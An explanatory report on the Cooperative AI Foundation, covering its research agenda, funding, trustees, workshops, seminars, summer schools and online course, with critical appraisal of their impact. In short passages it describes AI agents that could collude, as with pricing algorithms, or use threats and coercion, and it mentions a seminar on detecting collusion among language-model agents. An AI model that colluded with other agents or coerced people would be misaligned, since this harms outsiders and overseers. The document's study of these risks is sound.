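# How the Cooperative AI Foundation has tried to build a research field: workshops, summer schools, fellowships, grants and contests

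## What is cooperative AI, and why did it get a foundation?

Cooperative AI is research on AI systems that can find and achieve joint gains with other AI systems and with people, or that help people cooperate with each other. Examples range from two self-driving cars merging in heavy traffic to governments preparing for the next pandemic. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a charity that began in 2021 with a $15 million pledge, supports this research. It pays for projects and runs or co-funds workshops, summer schools, fellowships and contests. Much of this is field-building, work to increase the number, skill and connections of researchers on a subject.

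Computer scientists had studied cooperation among software agents for decades before CAIF existed. Its founders thought that researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems improve through training, had neglected the harder cases and made little use of what economists, political scientists and biologists already knew.

### When loyal agents fail their users

Suppose Ana and Ben each have an AI assistant that books clinic appointments. An assistant can reserve one slot (cooperate), or reserve several and cancel the spares at the last minute (defect). The clinic is only an illustration. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses the payoffs below for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known puzzle in game theory. Each cell lists Ana's gain first and Ben's second.

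| | Ben's assistant cooperates | Ben's assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's assistant cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Ana's assistant defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If Ben's assistant cooperates, Ana gets 1.5 if her assistant defects and 1 if it cooperates. If Ben's assistant defects, she gets 0 if hers defects and −0.5 if it cooperates. Ana gets half a point more either way if her assistant defects, so an assistant that works only for her will defect. Ben's assistant will defect for the same reason. Both users get 0, when each could have had 1. Neither assistant has malfunctioned or disobeyed anyone, and a cleverer assistant would make the same choice.

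Game theorists call this a mixed-motive setting, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Ana and Ben both prefer the top left cell to the bottom right one, but each would most like to be the only one who hoards. Their situation is also a social dilemma, a mixed-motive setting in which each party gains by not cooperating, but all do worse if none cooperates than if all do.

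The outcome depends on the agents' surroundings as much as on the agents themselves. Suppose the two assistants meet repeatedly, and Ben's cooperates until Ana's first defects, then defects forever. If Ana values each round at a fraction *d* of the round before, steady cooperation is worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + …, or 1/(1 − *d*). Defecting at once earns her 1.5 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so cooperation is better when *d* exceeds one third. The same loyal assistants can therefore do well by their users if they expect to meet again and care enough about future rounds.

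In its strategy for the year, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) concluded that even AI systems that are "perfectly safe on their own" may contribute to harm by interacting with others. The payoff table proves that this is possible, but how often real agents will face such payoffs is an empirical question.

### The argument of 2020

Dafoe, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* with seven co-authors from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for a workshop in December 2020. They place mixed-motive settings between two extremes, pure common interest and pure conflict. Cooperation is impossible only under pure conflict, which is rare. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and strictly rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

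Machine-learning researchers had nevertheless achieved their most famous multi-agent results in chess, go, two-player poker and StarCraft, where one side's gain is the other's loss. One technical attraction of such games is that a program can efficiently compute an optimal strategy with a guarantee against any opponent. To measure this preference, Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" and traced the citations. In machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers, around 10–15% of the citations to multi-agent work went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

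The gap is wide, but citations are an indirect sign of effort, and the researchers admit that their keywords are a rough proxy. They also note that multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several AI agents by trial and reward in a shared environment) was already turning towards cooperative games such as Hanabi and mixed-motive games such as Diplomacy, which makes it harder to argue that the work needed special support.

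Dafoe and colleagues name four capabilities an agent would need to cooperate well, and use small games to show where each one matters.

*Understanding* means taking into account the consequences of one's actions and the behaviour, beliefs and preferences of others. Suppose two researchers are choosing between two problems to work on. One prefers problem C, and the other is happy with either as long as they work together. If the flexible researcher does not know her colleague's preference, she may pick the other problem, and both lose. Knowing that preference is enough to prevent this.

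*Communication* matters when knowing the payoffs is not enough for players to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters gain 1 each if both hunt the stag, a hunter who tries it alone loses 1.2, and hunting hare yields 0 whatever the other does. A hunter therefore needs to be about 55% sure of the partner before the stag is worth the risk. Saying "stag" solves the problem, because a speaker who expects to be believed gains by following through. Talk works less well in Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each wants the other to swerve, because a driver who hears "I am going straight" may pretend not to have heard.

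*Commitment* is the ability to make a promise or threat that others can rely on. In Chicken, a driver who visibly cannot turn the wheel wins because the other driver will swerve to avoid a crash. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a plain promise to cooperate doesn't help because the other side will exploit it. But a promise to cooperate if and only if the other side does gives that side a choice between a payoff of 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting.

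*Institutions* are the rules, norms and organisations that shape the game. For example, the clinic could charge for late cancellations, and any fee above 0.5 for hoarding would make cooperation the better choice for both assistants. Dafoe and colleagues include informal norms as well as courts, voting systems and auctions. They cite the political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that changing the game is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

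This agenda differs from AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its user intends. Ana's assistant, for example, was perfectly aligned with her. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem between a person and the machine meant to serve them. Cooperative AI deals with the "horizontal" problem between several parties whose wishes all count, and it takes those wishes as given.

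### The downsides

Better cooperation can harm people outside the group. Criminals cooperate, and so do firms that fix prices. Dafoe and colleagues cite work in economics and law on how pricing algorithms may raise the risk that firms collude without explicit communication.

Coercion is a more awkward problem because it draws on the same skills as cooperation. An agent that understands its partner also knows its partner's weaknesses, and an agent that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat. Researchers cannot simply keep cooperation and remove coercion and competition, because punishment often sustains cooperation, as with the clinic's fee, and competition between groups has probably driven much of the growth of cooperation within them.

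Dafoe and his co-authors answer with the hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to leave people better off overall. They argue that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, and that mutual gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train gain no advantage over each other. They also point to history, in which larger cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

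The cancelling argument is the weakest of these. It works for threats that only transfer wealth between parties. For destructive capabilities such as nuclear weapons, the argument has to rely on deterrence, which can fail. The hypothesis also depends on the gains being widely shared, which no research programme can guarantee.

The aims of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) reflect this worry. The foundation says it wants "differential progress", meaning faster progress on skills that raise welfare in many settings than on skills equally useful for deception or threats. It defines cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many partners. Because the definition includes social welfare, a skilled extortionist doesn't count as cooperative. The foundation acknowledges on its website that these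 skills still need further research before anyone can define them fully.

### A bet on conversations

Little of this was new to specialists. Dafoe and colleagues cite the computer scientist Sarit Kraus, who in 1997 called for interdisciplinary work on mixed-motive problems. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether "cooperative AI" was more than a new label for multi-agent systems, game theory and human–machine interaction.

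They reply that a research field is a bet about where productive conversations lie. They thought useful conversations were not happening because researchers lacked a common goal, a shared vocabulary, and occasions to meet people outside their own community, including people outside AI. Biologists, economists, political scientists and psychologists had all worked on cooperation and learnt from each other, and they thought machine learning should join them. This claim is more about researchers than about machines, and it could turn out to be wrong, because the meetings might yield nothing that the separate fields would not have found by themselves.

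### How the charity began

On 4 May 2021 the journal *Nature* published a commentary, *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*, by Dafoe, Yoram Bachrach, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel. Four of the six had also written *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, summarised the commentary in his Alignment Newsletter as a call for AI researchers to work on systems that promote mutually beneficial joint action, rather than on autonomous systems in settings without other agents. According to *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), a notice from Larson's department, the Cheriton School of Computer Science at the University of Waterloo, the six also claimed that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. The case for a separate funder rests heavily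 on that claim, because if ordinary progress in AI produced cooperative agents anyway, the money would do more good elsewhere.

The commentary also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation said on its first website that the $15 million came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations. The funder has since changed its name twice. It appears as Polaris Ventures in an older version of the *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, and as Macroscopic Ventures in the March 2025 version.

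CAIF became a registered charity in England and Wales on 12 December 2022, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*. The Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* lists expenditure of about £92,000 in 2022, £2.35 million in 2023 and £1.73 million in 2024, and yearly income of between £1.97 million and £2.42 million. Nearly all the income came from donations and none from an endowment, which fits a pledge paid in instalments.

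The founding page named five prospective trustees: Dafoe, a political scientist; Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft; Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics; Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; and Ruairi Donnelly. The first three had co-written the *Nature* commentary. Of the five, only these three are still on the board, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, which dates their appointments to 30 June 2021 and lists Hadfield as chair.

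Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, joined the board of trustees in May 2025. *Audrey Tang Joins Board of Trustees* (Norman and Hammond, 2025) attributes her appointment to her part in building Join, Taiwan's online platform for public participation in government, and her interest in technology that helps people collaborate across social differences. Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, followed in June. In October 2025 CAIF announced the appointment of Graepel, a multi-agent researcher at Google DeepMind and University College London.

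With Dafoe now at DeepMind too, four of the six trustees work for an AI developer or for the founding donor. They give the charity expertise and access to companies that build AI agents. They also tie it closely to organisations that provide money or partners for its programmes, so there is reason to look for outside evidence when CAIF reports its own success.

For its first five years, CAIF had no chief executive. David Norman, as managing director, and Lewis Hammond, as research director, signed its strategy in 2024. In its 2026 job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, the foundation asked for someone to articulate "a compelling theory of change" (an account of how its activities lead to its goals) and find a wider range of funders. It added that even its basic understanding of cooperative AI might have to evolve, because capable AI agents were arriving sooner than it had expected.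 On 8 September 2026, CAIF announced that it had appointed Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, to start in October (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*).

### From an event to a result

The case for building a field starts from the fact that knowledge about cooperation is spread across many disciplines. Economists and game theorists can work out what self-interested parties will do under given rules, and can sometimes design rules that give each party a reason to be honest. Political scientists who study war have traced many failures of cooperation to private information and unenforceable promises. Biologists know how cooperation arises through selection, without reasoning, while psychologists and sociologists study how people form norms and decide whom to trust. Lawyers have experience with contracts, and cryptographers can prove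 a fact without revealing the data behind it.

Machine-learning researchers can train agents for settings too complicated to solve on paper. Such exchanges have produced results before. Dafoe and colleagues report that other researchers used deep learning to design auctions, and that a technique from poker programs later improved algorithms for mixed-motive games.

Each of CAIF's programmes should bring these people together in a different way. At a workshop, a game theorist and a machine-learning researcher may discover a problem that interests both and later write a paper that neither would have written alone. A summer school brings people together before they have settled on a subject. With a stipend, a doctoral student can spend years on cooperation and may later supervise others who do the same. Grants pay for the time of established researchers who have the skills but no money for this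 topic. A prize contest gives every entrant the same task and scoring, so that results from different groups can be compared, and it can attract programmers who have never read a paper on cooperation. The published research still has to reach the companies that build AI systems and the governments that oversee them. In 2024, CAIF listed the limited attention of both among the obstacles.

Any of these steps can fail. The people at the workshop may have known each other already, the student might have chosen the topic without the stipend, and contest entrants may learn little beyond how to score well. When the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) assesses a project, it asks, among other things, whether the work would probably happen anyway. It gives priority to improvements over the next 10 to 20 years that would have been unlikely without its support. Evaluators call the difference between what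 happened and what would have happened without a programme its counterfactual effect. Counts of applicants cannot measure this effect, and participants can only guess at it. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, acknowledged that such programmes typically take years to show measurable impact and that the charity's reporting therefore dealt mainly with activities and the reasons for them.

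### The programmes by date

Most of the dates below come from the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Blog* and from Tilli. The foundation's undated *Announcements* cover the first grants, and its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* covers the latest call. ARIA is a British government research agency.

| Date | Programme |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | First Cooperative AI workshop, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, before CAIF existed |
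| After May 2021 | First grants, for research at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Oxford |
| 2023 | First summer school |
| 2023 | Melting Pot contest, for agents trained by reinforcement learning |
| 2024 | Retreat for senior researchers, in Santa Cruz, California |
| 2024 | Online curriculum |
| 2024 | Concordia contest, for agents built on language models |
| January 2025 | First PhD fellows announced |
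| July 2025 | Review of partnerships with PIBBSS and MATS, two outside programmes for early-career researchers |
| June 2026 | End of the first cooperative AI fellowship in Africa |
| June 2026 | Joint call of up to $10 million for research on the risks of many interacting AI agents |

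## Who came to the workshops, and what did they produce?

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, hosted two Cooperative AI workshops, in December 2020 and December 2021, which together accepted 61 papers. That count is less informative than it seems because of how such workshops operate.

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at annual conferences, where acceptance carries about as much prestige as a journal article does in other fields. A workshop is a smaller event attached to a conference, usually lasting a day and covering one topic. Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 Call for Workshops*, describes workshops as informal and invites any group of researchers to propose one. The organisers then find the speakers, publicise the programme and chair the day. Invited speakers give talks, and researchers whose papers were accepted present posters and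 explain their work to attendees.

The review was quick. In the original call for papers, NeurIPS's *CoopAI2020* (2020), the organisers gave authors until 18 September to submit up to eight pages and promised decisions by 1 October. They later moved the deadline to 2 October and gave reviewers four weeks. Accepted papers were "non-archival", meaning that the workshop put them online but this did not count as formal publication, so authors could still send the same work to a conference or journal.

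These rules make it easy to gather people for a workshop, because the conference supplies an audience, reviewers volunteer, and authors give up nothing by taking part. But someone with a half-finished paper on bargaining or robot teamwork could submit it without changing their research. A long list of papers may therefore show only that many people were already working on related subjects.

### Two days at NeurIPS

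The first workshop took place online on 12 December 2020, six months before CAIF became a company. *Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020) lists nine organisers. Seven were computer scientists or machine-learning researchers, and the other two were Dafoe, from political science, and Hadfield, from law and economics. Dafoe, Hadfield, Horvitz and Amodei later became trustees of CAIF, though Amodei resigned on 1 March 2025, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024).

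After Graepel and Dafoe presented *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, five invited speakers gave half-hour talks. Two brought ideas from the social sciences that machine-learning researchers seldom used. Hadfield argued that human cooperation depends on rules that third parties enforce, as well as on preferences, promises and reciprocity between pairs of people. She said researchers should therefore train agents in environments where the group punishes those who break its norms. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, distinguished reaching a good outcome under given rules from choosing the rules. He thought it fairly clear how AI could help with the first and much less clear how it could help with the second, and asked whether there could be an AI of constitutional design.

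The other three speakers worked on AI. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin discussed "ad hoc teamwork", in which an agent must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates and cannot agree a plan in advance. Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University presented software that helps human operators look after patients at home, steer autonomous vehicles remotely or serve bank customers. William Isaac of DeepMind asked whether cooperation could make AI and society fairer.

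Most of the day left little room for the conversations the organisers wanted. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's event page, speakers recorded their talks beforehand. The live programme consisted mainly of six 15-minute question sessions and one hour of posters in GatherTown, an online meeting space. Researchers from different fields, such as political science and machine learning, had roughly that hour to meet by chance.

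The second workshop, on 14 December 2021, was also online. CAIF existed by then and sponsored it alongside DeepMind. Five new organisers took over, all from machine learning: Edward Hughes, Natasha Jaques, Jakob Foerster, Kalesha Bullard and Noam Brown. They doubled the time for posters and chose two themes. The first was how to give agents a reason to cooperate, and the second was how agents that already have a reason to cooperate can settle on shared conventions, especially with partners they have never met.

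| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | 9, of whom 7 from computing | 5, all from computing |
| Invited speakers | 5 | 6 |
| Invited speakers from law or social science | 2 (Hadfield, Fearon) | 1 (Muthukrishna) |
| Accepted papers | 26 | 35 |
| Best-paper awards | 4 | 4 |
| Time for posters | 1 hour | 2 hours |

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2021) promised speakers from fields ranging from machine learning to political science, economics and law. Only one of the six invited speakers, Michael Muthukrishna, worked outside computing. He is an economic psychologist at the London School of Economics and spoke on cultural evolution. Two of the computer scientists did work close to economics. Ariel Procaccia designs methods for fair division and for selecting citizens' assemblies, and Nika Haghtalab studies how learning algorithms behave when people respond to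 economic incentives. Dafoe sat on the panel and Hadfield gave the closing remarks, but both had helped to organise the first workshop. NeurIPS (2021) had also listed Michael Tomasello in its call for papers. Tomasello, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute known for comparing cooperation in children and apes, did not appear in the final programme.

The 2021 organisers added a mentoring scheme for junior researchers, meaning those less than three years into a PhD, who wanted help with a paper for the workshop. A senior researcher with relevant expertise would give each one or two hours of feedback on the method and the draft, by email and in a call. The organisers matched pairs as people applied, and said they would favour applicants from under-represented groups if mentors ran short, which was already happening when NeurIPS circulated the call.

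The mentoring was the part of either workshop most likely to change a piece of research, because it came before submission. It is also the least documented. The Cooperative AI Foundation does not say on its workshop page how many pairs there were, and it does not mark the papers that had a mentor, so there is no way to compare them with the rest.

### How much of the research was new?

The four best papers of 2020 give an idea of the work the workshop attracted. In *Too Many Cooks*, Rose Wang and colleagues built agents that share a kitchen and infer which task each partner has taken on, to decide when to help and when to work separately. *Learning Social Learning*, by Kamal Ndousse and colleagues, was about agents that learn by watching more expert agents. Xavier Puig and colleagues set a challenge called *Watch-And-Help*, in which an agent sees someone do a household task once and must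 then help with it in a different home. Rohin Shah and nine co-authors argued that an agent does better if it learns what a person wants while helping than if it learns first and acts afterwards.

Ten of the 26 titles concern equilibria, voting or some other topic in game theory or social choice. Game theory was therefore present from the start, though mostly in the form computer scientists already practised. Several other papers were only loosely connected to cooperation between parties whose interests differ. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, for example, is about comparing two descriptions of what an agent should aim for. This topic belongs to alignment rather than cooperative AI under the distinction that Dafoe and colleagues drew.

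At least four of the papers were clearly finished before the workshop's deadline of 2 October 2020 and cannot have resulted from the workshop. The main NeurIPS conference had already accepted two of them: *No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, which won one of the conference's best-paper awards, and a paper by Gabriele Farina and Tuomas Sandholm on computing such equilibria quickly. *Too Many Cooks* had been online since March and *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* since June.

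A fifth, *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, almost certainly doesn't either. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight for control of Europe and normally negotiate before each move, but in the "no-press" version they cannot talk. Jonathan Gray, Adam Lerer, Anton Bakhtin and Noam Brown, at Facebook's AI laboratory, trained a program on records of human games. Before each move, the program also searched one step ahead for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player would gain much by changing only their own plan. In anonymous games on a Diplomacy website, it ranked among the top 2% of human players.

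Gray and colleagues posted the paper online on 6 October, four days after the workshop's deadline and more than three weeks before its decisions. ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, published it in 2021. Such a program takes months to build and test, so the workshop gave this work an audience but did not prompt it. The researchers were also trying to make a strong player rather than one that leaves everybody better off. A count of accepted papers can therefore include impressive research that is weak evidence of the workshop's influence.

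So at least five papers were finished or well advanced by the deadline. The other 21 could have been written for the workshop, but the published list gives no starting dates, and a paper that first appeared online in the autumn may have been in progress for a year. The workshop may have prompted anywhere from zero to 21 papers, but the number is probably near zero, given how long experiments take.

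The reviewers' names also suggest that many authors at the first workshop were people the organisers already knew. Of the 49 people whom the organisers thanked for reviewing, 15 were co-authors of an accepted paper. This overlap is common at workshops and is no sign of favouritism, since authors and reviewers were anonymous to each other.

Only nine of the second workshop's 35 papers had an author who had also appeared on the 2020 paper list. The newcomers wrote about subjects as different as mobile-phone networks, vehicle routing, trust in robots and the regulation of disinformation. They were new to the workshop, but some had surely studied multi-agent systems for years. The organisers had also tightened the rules, asking for new work and excluding papers that the main NeurIPS conference or five other AI conferences had already accepted, so a repeat of the two papers from 2020 was no longer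 possible.

Later publication is some evidence of a workshop paper's quality, but it does not show that the workshop led to the publication. *Learning Social Learning* appeared at ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, in 2021 under the title *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. Jaques, one of its authors, was a moderator and panellist at the 2020 workshop and helped to run the next one. Brown was an author in 2020 and an organiser in 2021. The workshop seems to have led both of them to become more involved, though their research was already under way.

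*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, appeared in 2021 at AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems. It describes a kind of agreement that people can make when they delegate bargaining. Suppose Ana and Ben each send an assistant to bargain for them, and neither knows how the assistants will play. They can still agree that, if talks break down, the assistants will settle the matter in a less damaging way than an open fight. As long as both assistants bargain exactly as they would have without this agreement, neither Ana nor Ben can end up worse off, and nobody has to predict the result. In March 2026, Nathaniel Sauerberg of the University of Texas at Austin, one of CAIF's PhD fellows, gave a seminar for the foundation on the same idea.

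Conitzer helped organise the 2020 workshop and had already worked on such problems for years, so he hardly needed the workshops to draw him into the field. Sauerberg is a more relevant case because he was a younger researcher who took up an idea from the first workshop, but he could just as easily have found that idea in the published paper.

### The seminars

CAIF's next regular meetings were online talks. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2022) planned a fortnightly series called *New Directions in Cooperative AI* and offered $5,000 for each accepted talk proposal, because the unusual format took extra effort to prepare. Speakers had to set out a line of research that many others could pursue and that CAIF could support, rather than present finished results. Invited discussants then responded.

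The design was sensible for a new funder that needed ideas, but the series did not last. The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of past events shows seven seminars between 20 January and 19 May 2022, then none for more than three years. Six of the seven had a speaker who had already taken part in a NeurIPS workshop as an organiser, speaker, author or reviewer. Wolfram Barfuss, a researcher at Tübingen and Princeton, gave the other seminar, on collective cooperative intelligence.

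Seminars resumed in June 2025 with a talk by Lewis Hammond, the Cooperative AI Foundation's research director, on the risks of many interacting AI agents. The foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI* describes the new series as monthly, and there had been close to that many talks, 14, by September 2026. This time only three had a speaker from the NeurIPS workshops. The subjects have changed with the technology, and several talks have dealt with agents built on language models, including one on detecting collusion between them. Most speakers still come from computing or AI companies. Seminars are also less effective than in-person meetings at building connections, since viewers can watch the recording without speaking to anyone.

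### Retreats for smaller groups

In 2024, CAIF held a summer retreat for senior researchers in Santa Cruz, California. A retreat is longer and smaller than a poster session, which should help people from different fields get past introductions. It also costs the host more per person, because the host usually has to pay for rooms and meals that conference attendees would buy themselves.

Tilli, an associate director at CAIF, reports that a majority of participants said the retreat had seeded new collaborations and helped them clarify their research priorities. This is the most direct evidence that any of these meetings led people to work together, but it is fairly weak. "A majority" could be 51% or 95%, and Tilli's summary omits how many people came and how many answered. More importantly, a seeded collaboration may be a joint paper, a grant application or just a promise to talk again. People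 tend to leave a good retreat with many plans, so a count a year or two later of the papers and projects that participants had started together would be much stronger evidence, particularly if it excluded pairs who had worked together before.

In October 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation published the conclusions of a retreat discussion on using AI to help people cooperate. The participants first imagined what success would look like, then discussed tools for public deliberation, and finally how to expand those tools from small trials to a whole society. They thought good deliberation should let people change their minds, so software should do more than record fixed preferences. They recommended starting with low-stakes decisions and moving to more important ones as the tools gained legitimacy. Their suggested trial locations included California, Taiwan and Estonia.

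They also discussed the risks that biased training data might tilt the outcome of a debate, that malicious or fanatical groups might exploit the tools, and that authoritarian governments might use them to strengthen their hold on power. The published result is a set of priorities rather than research findings, so its value depends on whether anyone acts on them.

### Democracy in Seoul

About 50 invited people attended a one-day workshop on the same theme at a hotel in Seoul on 5 July 2026. CAIF hosted it with the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes work on emerging technologies, with sponsorship from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. The workshop was a satellite of ICML, timed for researchers already travelling to the conference.

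The Foresight Institute's *Supercooperation* names 50 people, including staff of Google DeepMind and Meta, academics, civil servants, and people who run citizens' assemblies or build software for public debate. Only one of them, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, had been an author, speaker, organiser or listed reviewer at the NeurIPS workshops. Six worked for the two hosts. The group had many more people who deal with politics in practice than the crowd in 2020, but hardly any more economists or game theorists.

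Speakers described tools already in use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) describes Team Mirai, a Japanese party founded in 2025 that won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026. A citizen reports a problem to the party's chatbot, which asks questions and drafts a proposal. The party receives the AI's summary only if the citizen confirms that it is accurate, and a proposal with enough support may reach the legislature. The party takes no position on divisive subjects and holds a direct vote instead. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys presented Habermolt, a system from Singapore in which an AI agent learns a user's views and argues for them in online debates. Users can read what their agent wrote and correct it.

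The day ended with a poll in which 57 people cast 1,165 votes on 33 statements through Pol.is, a program that finds points of agreement in a group. The most widely supported statement was that most current AI cooperation tools will fail under real political incentives. Participants most strongly rejected the prediction that by 2036 people would be better off handing decisions to AI agents. The poll measures the opinions of a hand-picked group, but their pessimism about the tools is more telling because many of them build or study such tools and had good reason to be hopeful.

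The Foresight Institute says that attendees gained "lasting collaborations", but it gives no count, and three months is too short to know whether they will last. The organisers did not ask for papers, so the workshop cannot be judged by the same measure as those at NeurIPS.

### Why did the NeurIPS workshops stop?

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Events* lists no NeurIPS workshop after 2021, and there is no clear sign that CAIF has since run or sponsored a Cooperative AI workshop with its own call for papers at any machine-learning conference. It has taken part in these conferences in other ways. It ran contests as part of NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024, and ICLR lists a social event that CAIF hosted with the Institute for Decentralized AI for researchers on multi-agent systems and related subjects. Hammond, a member of CAIF's staff, was due to sit on a panel at a workshop that ICML (2026) scheduled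 for 10 July 2026, but this does not show that CAIF sponsored the workshop.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has not given a public reason. In its 2024 strategy, it said it would try a broad range of activities, learn what worked and then make bolder bets, but it did not mention the workshops. One plausible explanation is that the five people who ran the second workshop were volunteers with other jobs, and nobody took over. Another is that CAIF decided it could do more with its own events, where it chooses the guests and they have days to talk instead of an hour.

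Anyone could submit a paper to the NeurIPS workshops, and a student unknown to the organisers could win a place through anonymous review. The Seoul workshop was by invitation. Smaller meetings may lead to closer collaboration, but the hosts must already know whom to invite, which is a disadvantage for a charity that wants to find people outside its own circle.

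## What do the summer schools teach, and to whom?

Every year since 2023, CAIF has brought roughly 50 students and early-career researchers together for four or five days of lectures, posters and group work. Unlike the workshop in Seoul, the summer schools take applications, so people can get a place without already knowing anyone at CAIF.

The place and dates of the first school come from a notice on the Women in Machine Learning mailing list. Most of the other details below come from CAIF's calls for applications, such as *Summer School 2024*, and its own reports on each event.

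| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | London | Santa Cruz, California | Marlow, near London | Toronto |
| Dates | 16–19 July | 19–23 June | 9–13 July | 3–7 August |
| Participants | Around 50 | 46 | Over 65 | 45 |
| Listed lecturers, without CAIF staff | 8, all from computing | 7, of whom 6 from computing and 1 from law and economics | 9, of whom 6 from computing | 6, of whom 5 from computing and 1 from law |
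| Fee for students / professionals | £249 / £499 | $350 / $700 | £250 / £500 | £275 / £550 |
| Financial aid | Fee waivers, travel help on request | Fee waivers, travel help on request | Fee waivers, bursaries | Fee waivers, bursaries |

CAIF gives no applicant numbers in these calls and reports. In 2025 it said only that, over the previous two years, it had received many more applications than it had places.

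The fee covers a hotel room, breakfasts, lunches and one dinner, and people whose employer or university won't pay can ask for a waiver. Many seem to have done so. If all 46 attendees in 2024 had paid the student fee, CAIF would have collected $16,100, or about £12,700. CAIF's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) lists a total income from charitable activities of only £8,165. Unless CAIF recorded fees under another heading, at least a third of the attendees paid nothing.

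Computer scientists have done most of the teaching. They account for 25 of the 30 lecturers in the table, counting people once for each year they taught. Four of the eight lecturers in 2023 (Noam Brown, Jakob Foerster, Edward Hughes and Natasha Jaques) had organised the NeurIPS workshop in 2021. The schools have taught ideas from economics, including game theory, though none of the 30 lecturers had their main post in an economics department. In Marlow, for example, two computer scientists taught game theory. Kate Larson lectured on when members of a coalition would do better to leave it, and Vincent Conitzer on kinds of cooperation that are open to AI agents but not to people.

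### From introduction to advanced programme

In *Summer School 2025*, the call for its third school, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) offered "a firm grounding" in the field to people in AI, computer science and related disciplines "such as sociology and economics". The 2023 and 2024 calls were similar but didn't mention sociology or economics, and in 2023 CAIF expected every applicant to know some AI and the mathematics behind it. Most participants in 2024 had just started a PhD or hoped to start one soon.

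In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025), managing director David Norman wrote that he wanted more people with strong computer science and a grounding in game theory, but also social scientists, researchers on complex systems, and people who apply theory in the real world. He said the foundation tries to select for this mix, but he didn't say how many of the 65 or so participants came from each group, so we can't check how well it succeeded.

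The fourth school had a different purpose. CAIF's *Summer School 2026* describes it as "an advanced programme" for early-career professionals "already working in or studying cooperative AI". Applicants first had to send something they had written in the past two years on cooperative AI or a closely related topic. CAIF then invited some of them to apply in full. It advised people without such writing to start with its online course.

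The change makes sense because a school with 45 places can't train a whole field, and a team with about half a week to plan a project will get further if everyone already knows the Prisoner's Dilemma. The rule is also less strict than it sounds, because CAIF accepted course essays and blog posts as well as published papers. An economist could probably have met it with a paper on bargaining.

Still, the school has become a poor way to find newcomers. A sociologist who has never heard of cooperative AI has no reason to have written about it, and may not recognise her own work as "closely related". If most of the class of 2026 are still working on cooperative AI in 2028, that would be weak evidence that the school drew them in, since nearly all of them were working on it before they came. The earlier schools, with more people at the start of a PhD, had a better chance of changing someone's direction.

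### The online course

The Cooperative AI Foundation now recruits newcomers mainly through an eight-week online course, *Introduction to Cooperative AI*. Each week, participants read for a few hours and join a 90-minute discussion led by someone who works in the field. The course takes 36 to 44 hours in total, about as much time as a week at the summer school, but participants can fit it around a job and don't have to travel.

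The course introduces cooperative AI, then covers game theory and mixed-motive settings. Next come large systems of agents, the design of cooperative agents, the infrastructure they need, and AI that helps people cooperate. The last two weeks cover how cooperative AI research can backfire and how to choose which problems to work on.

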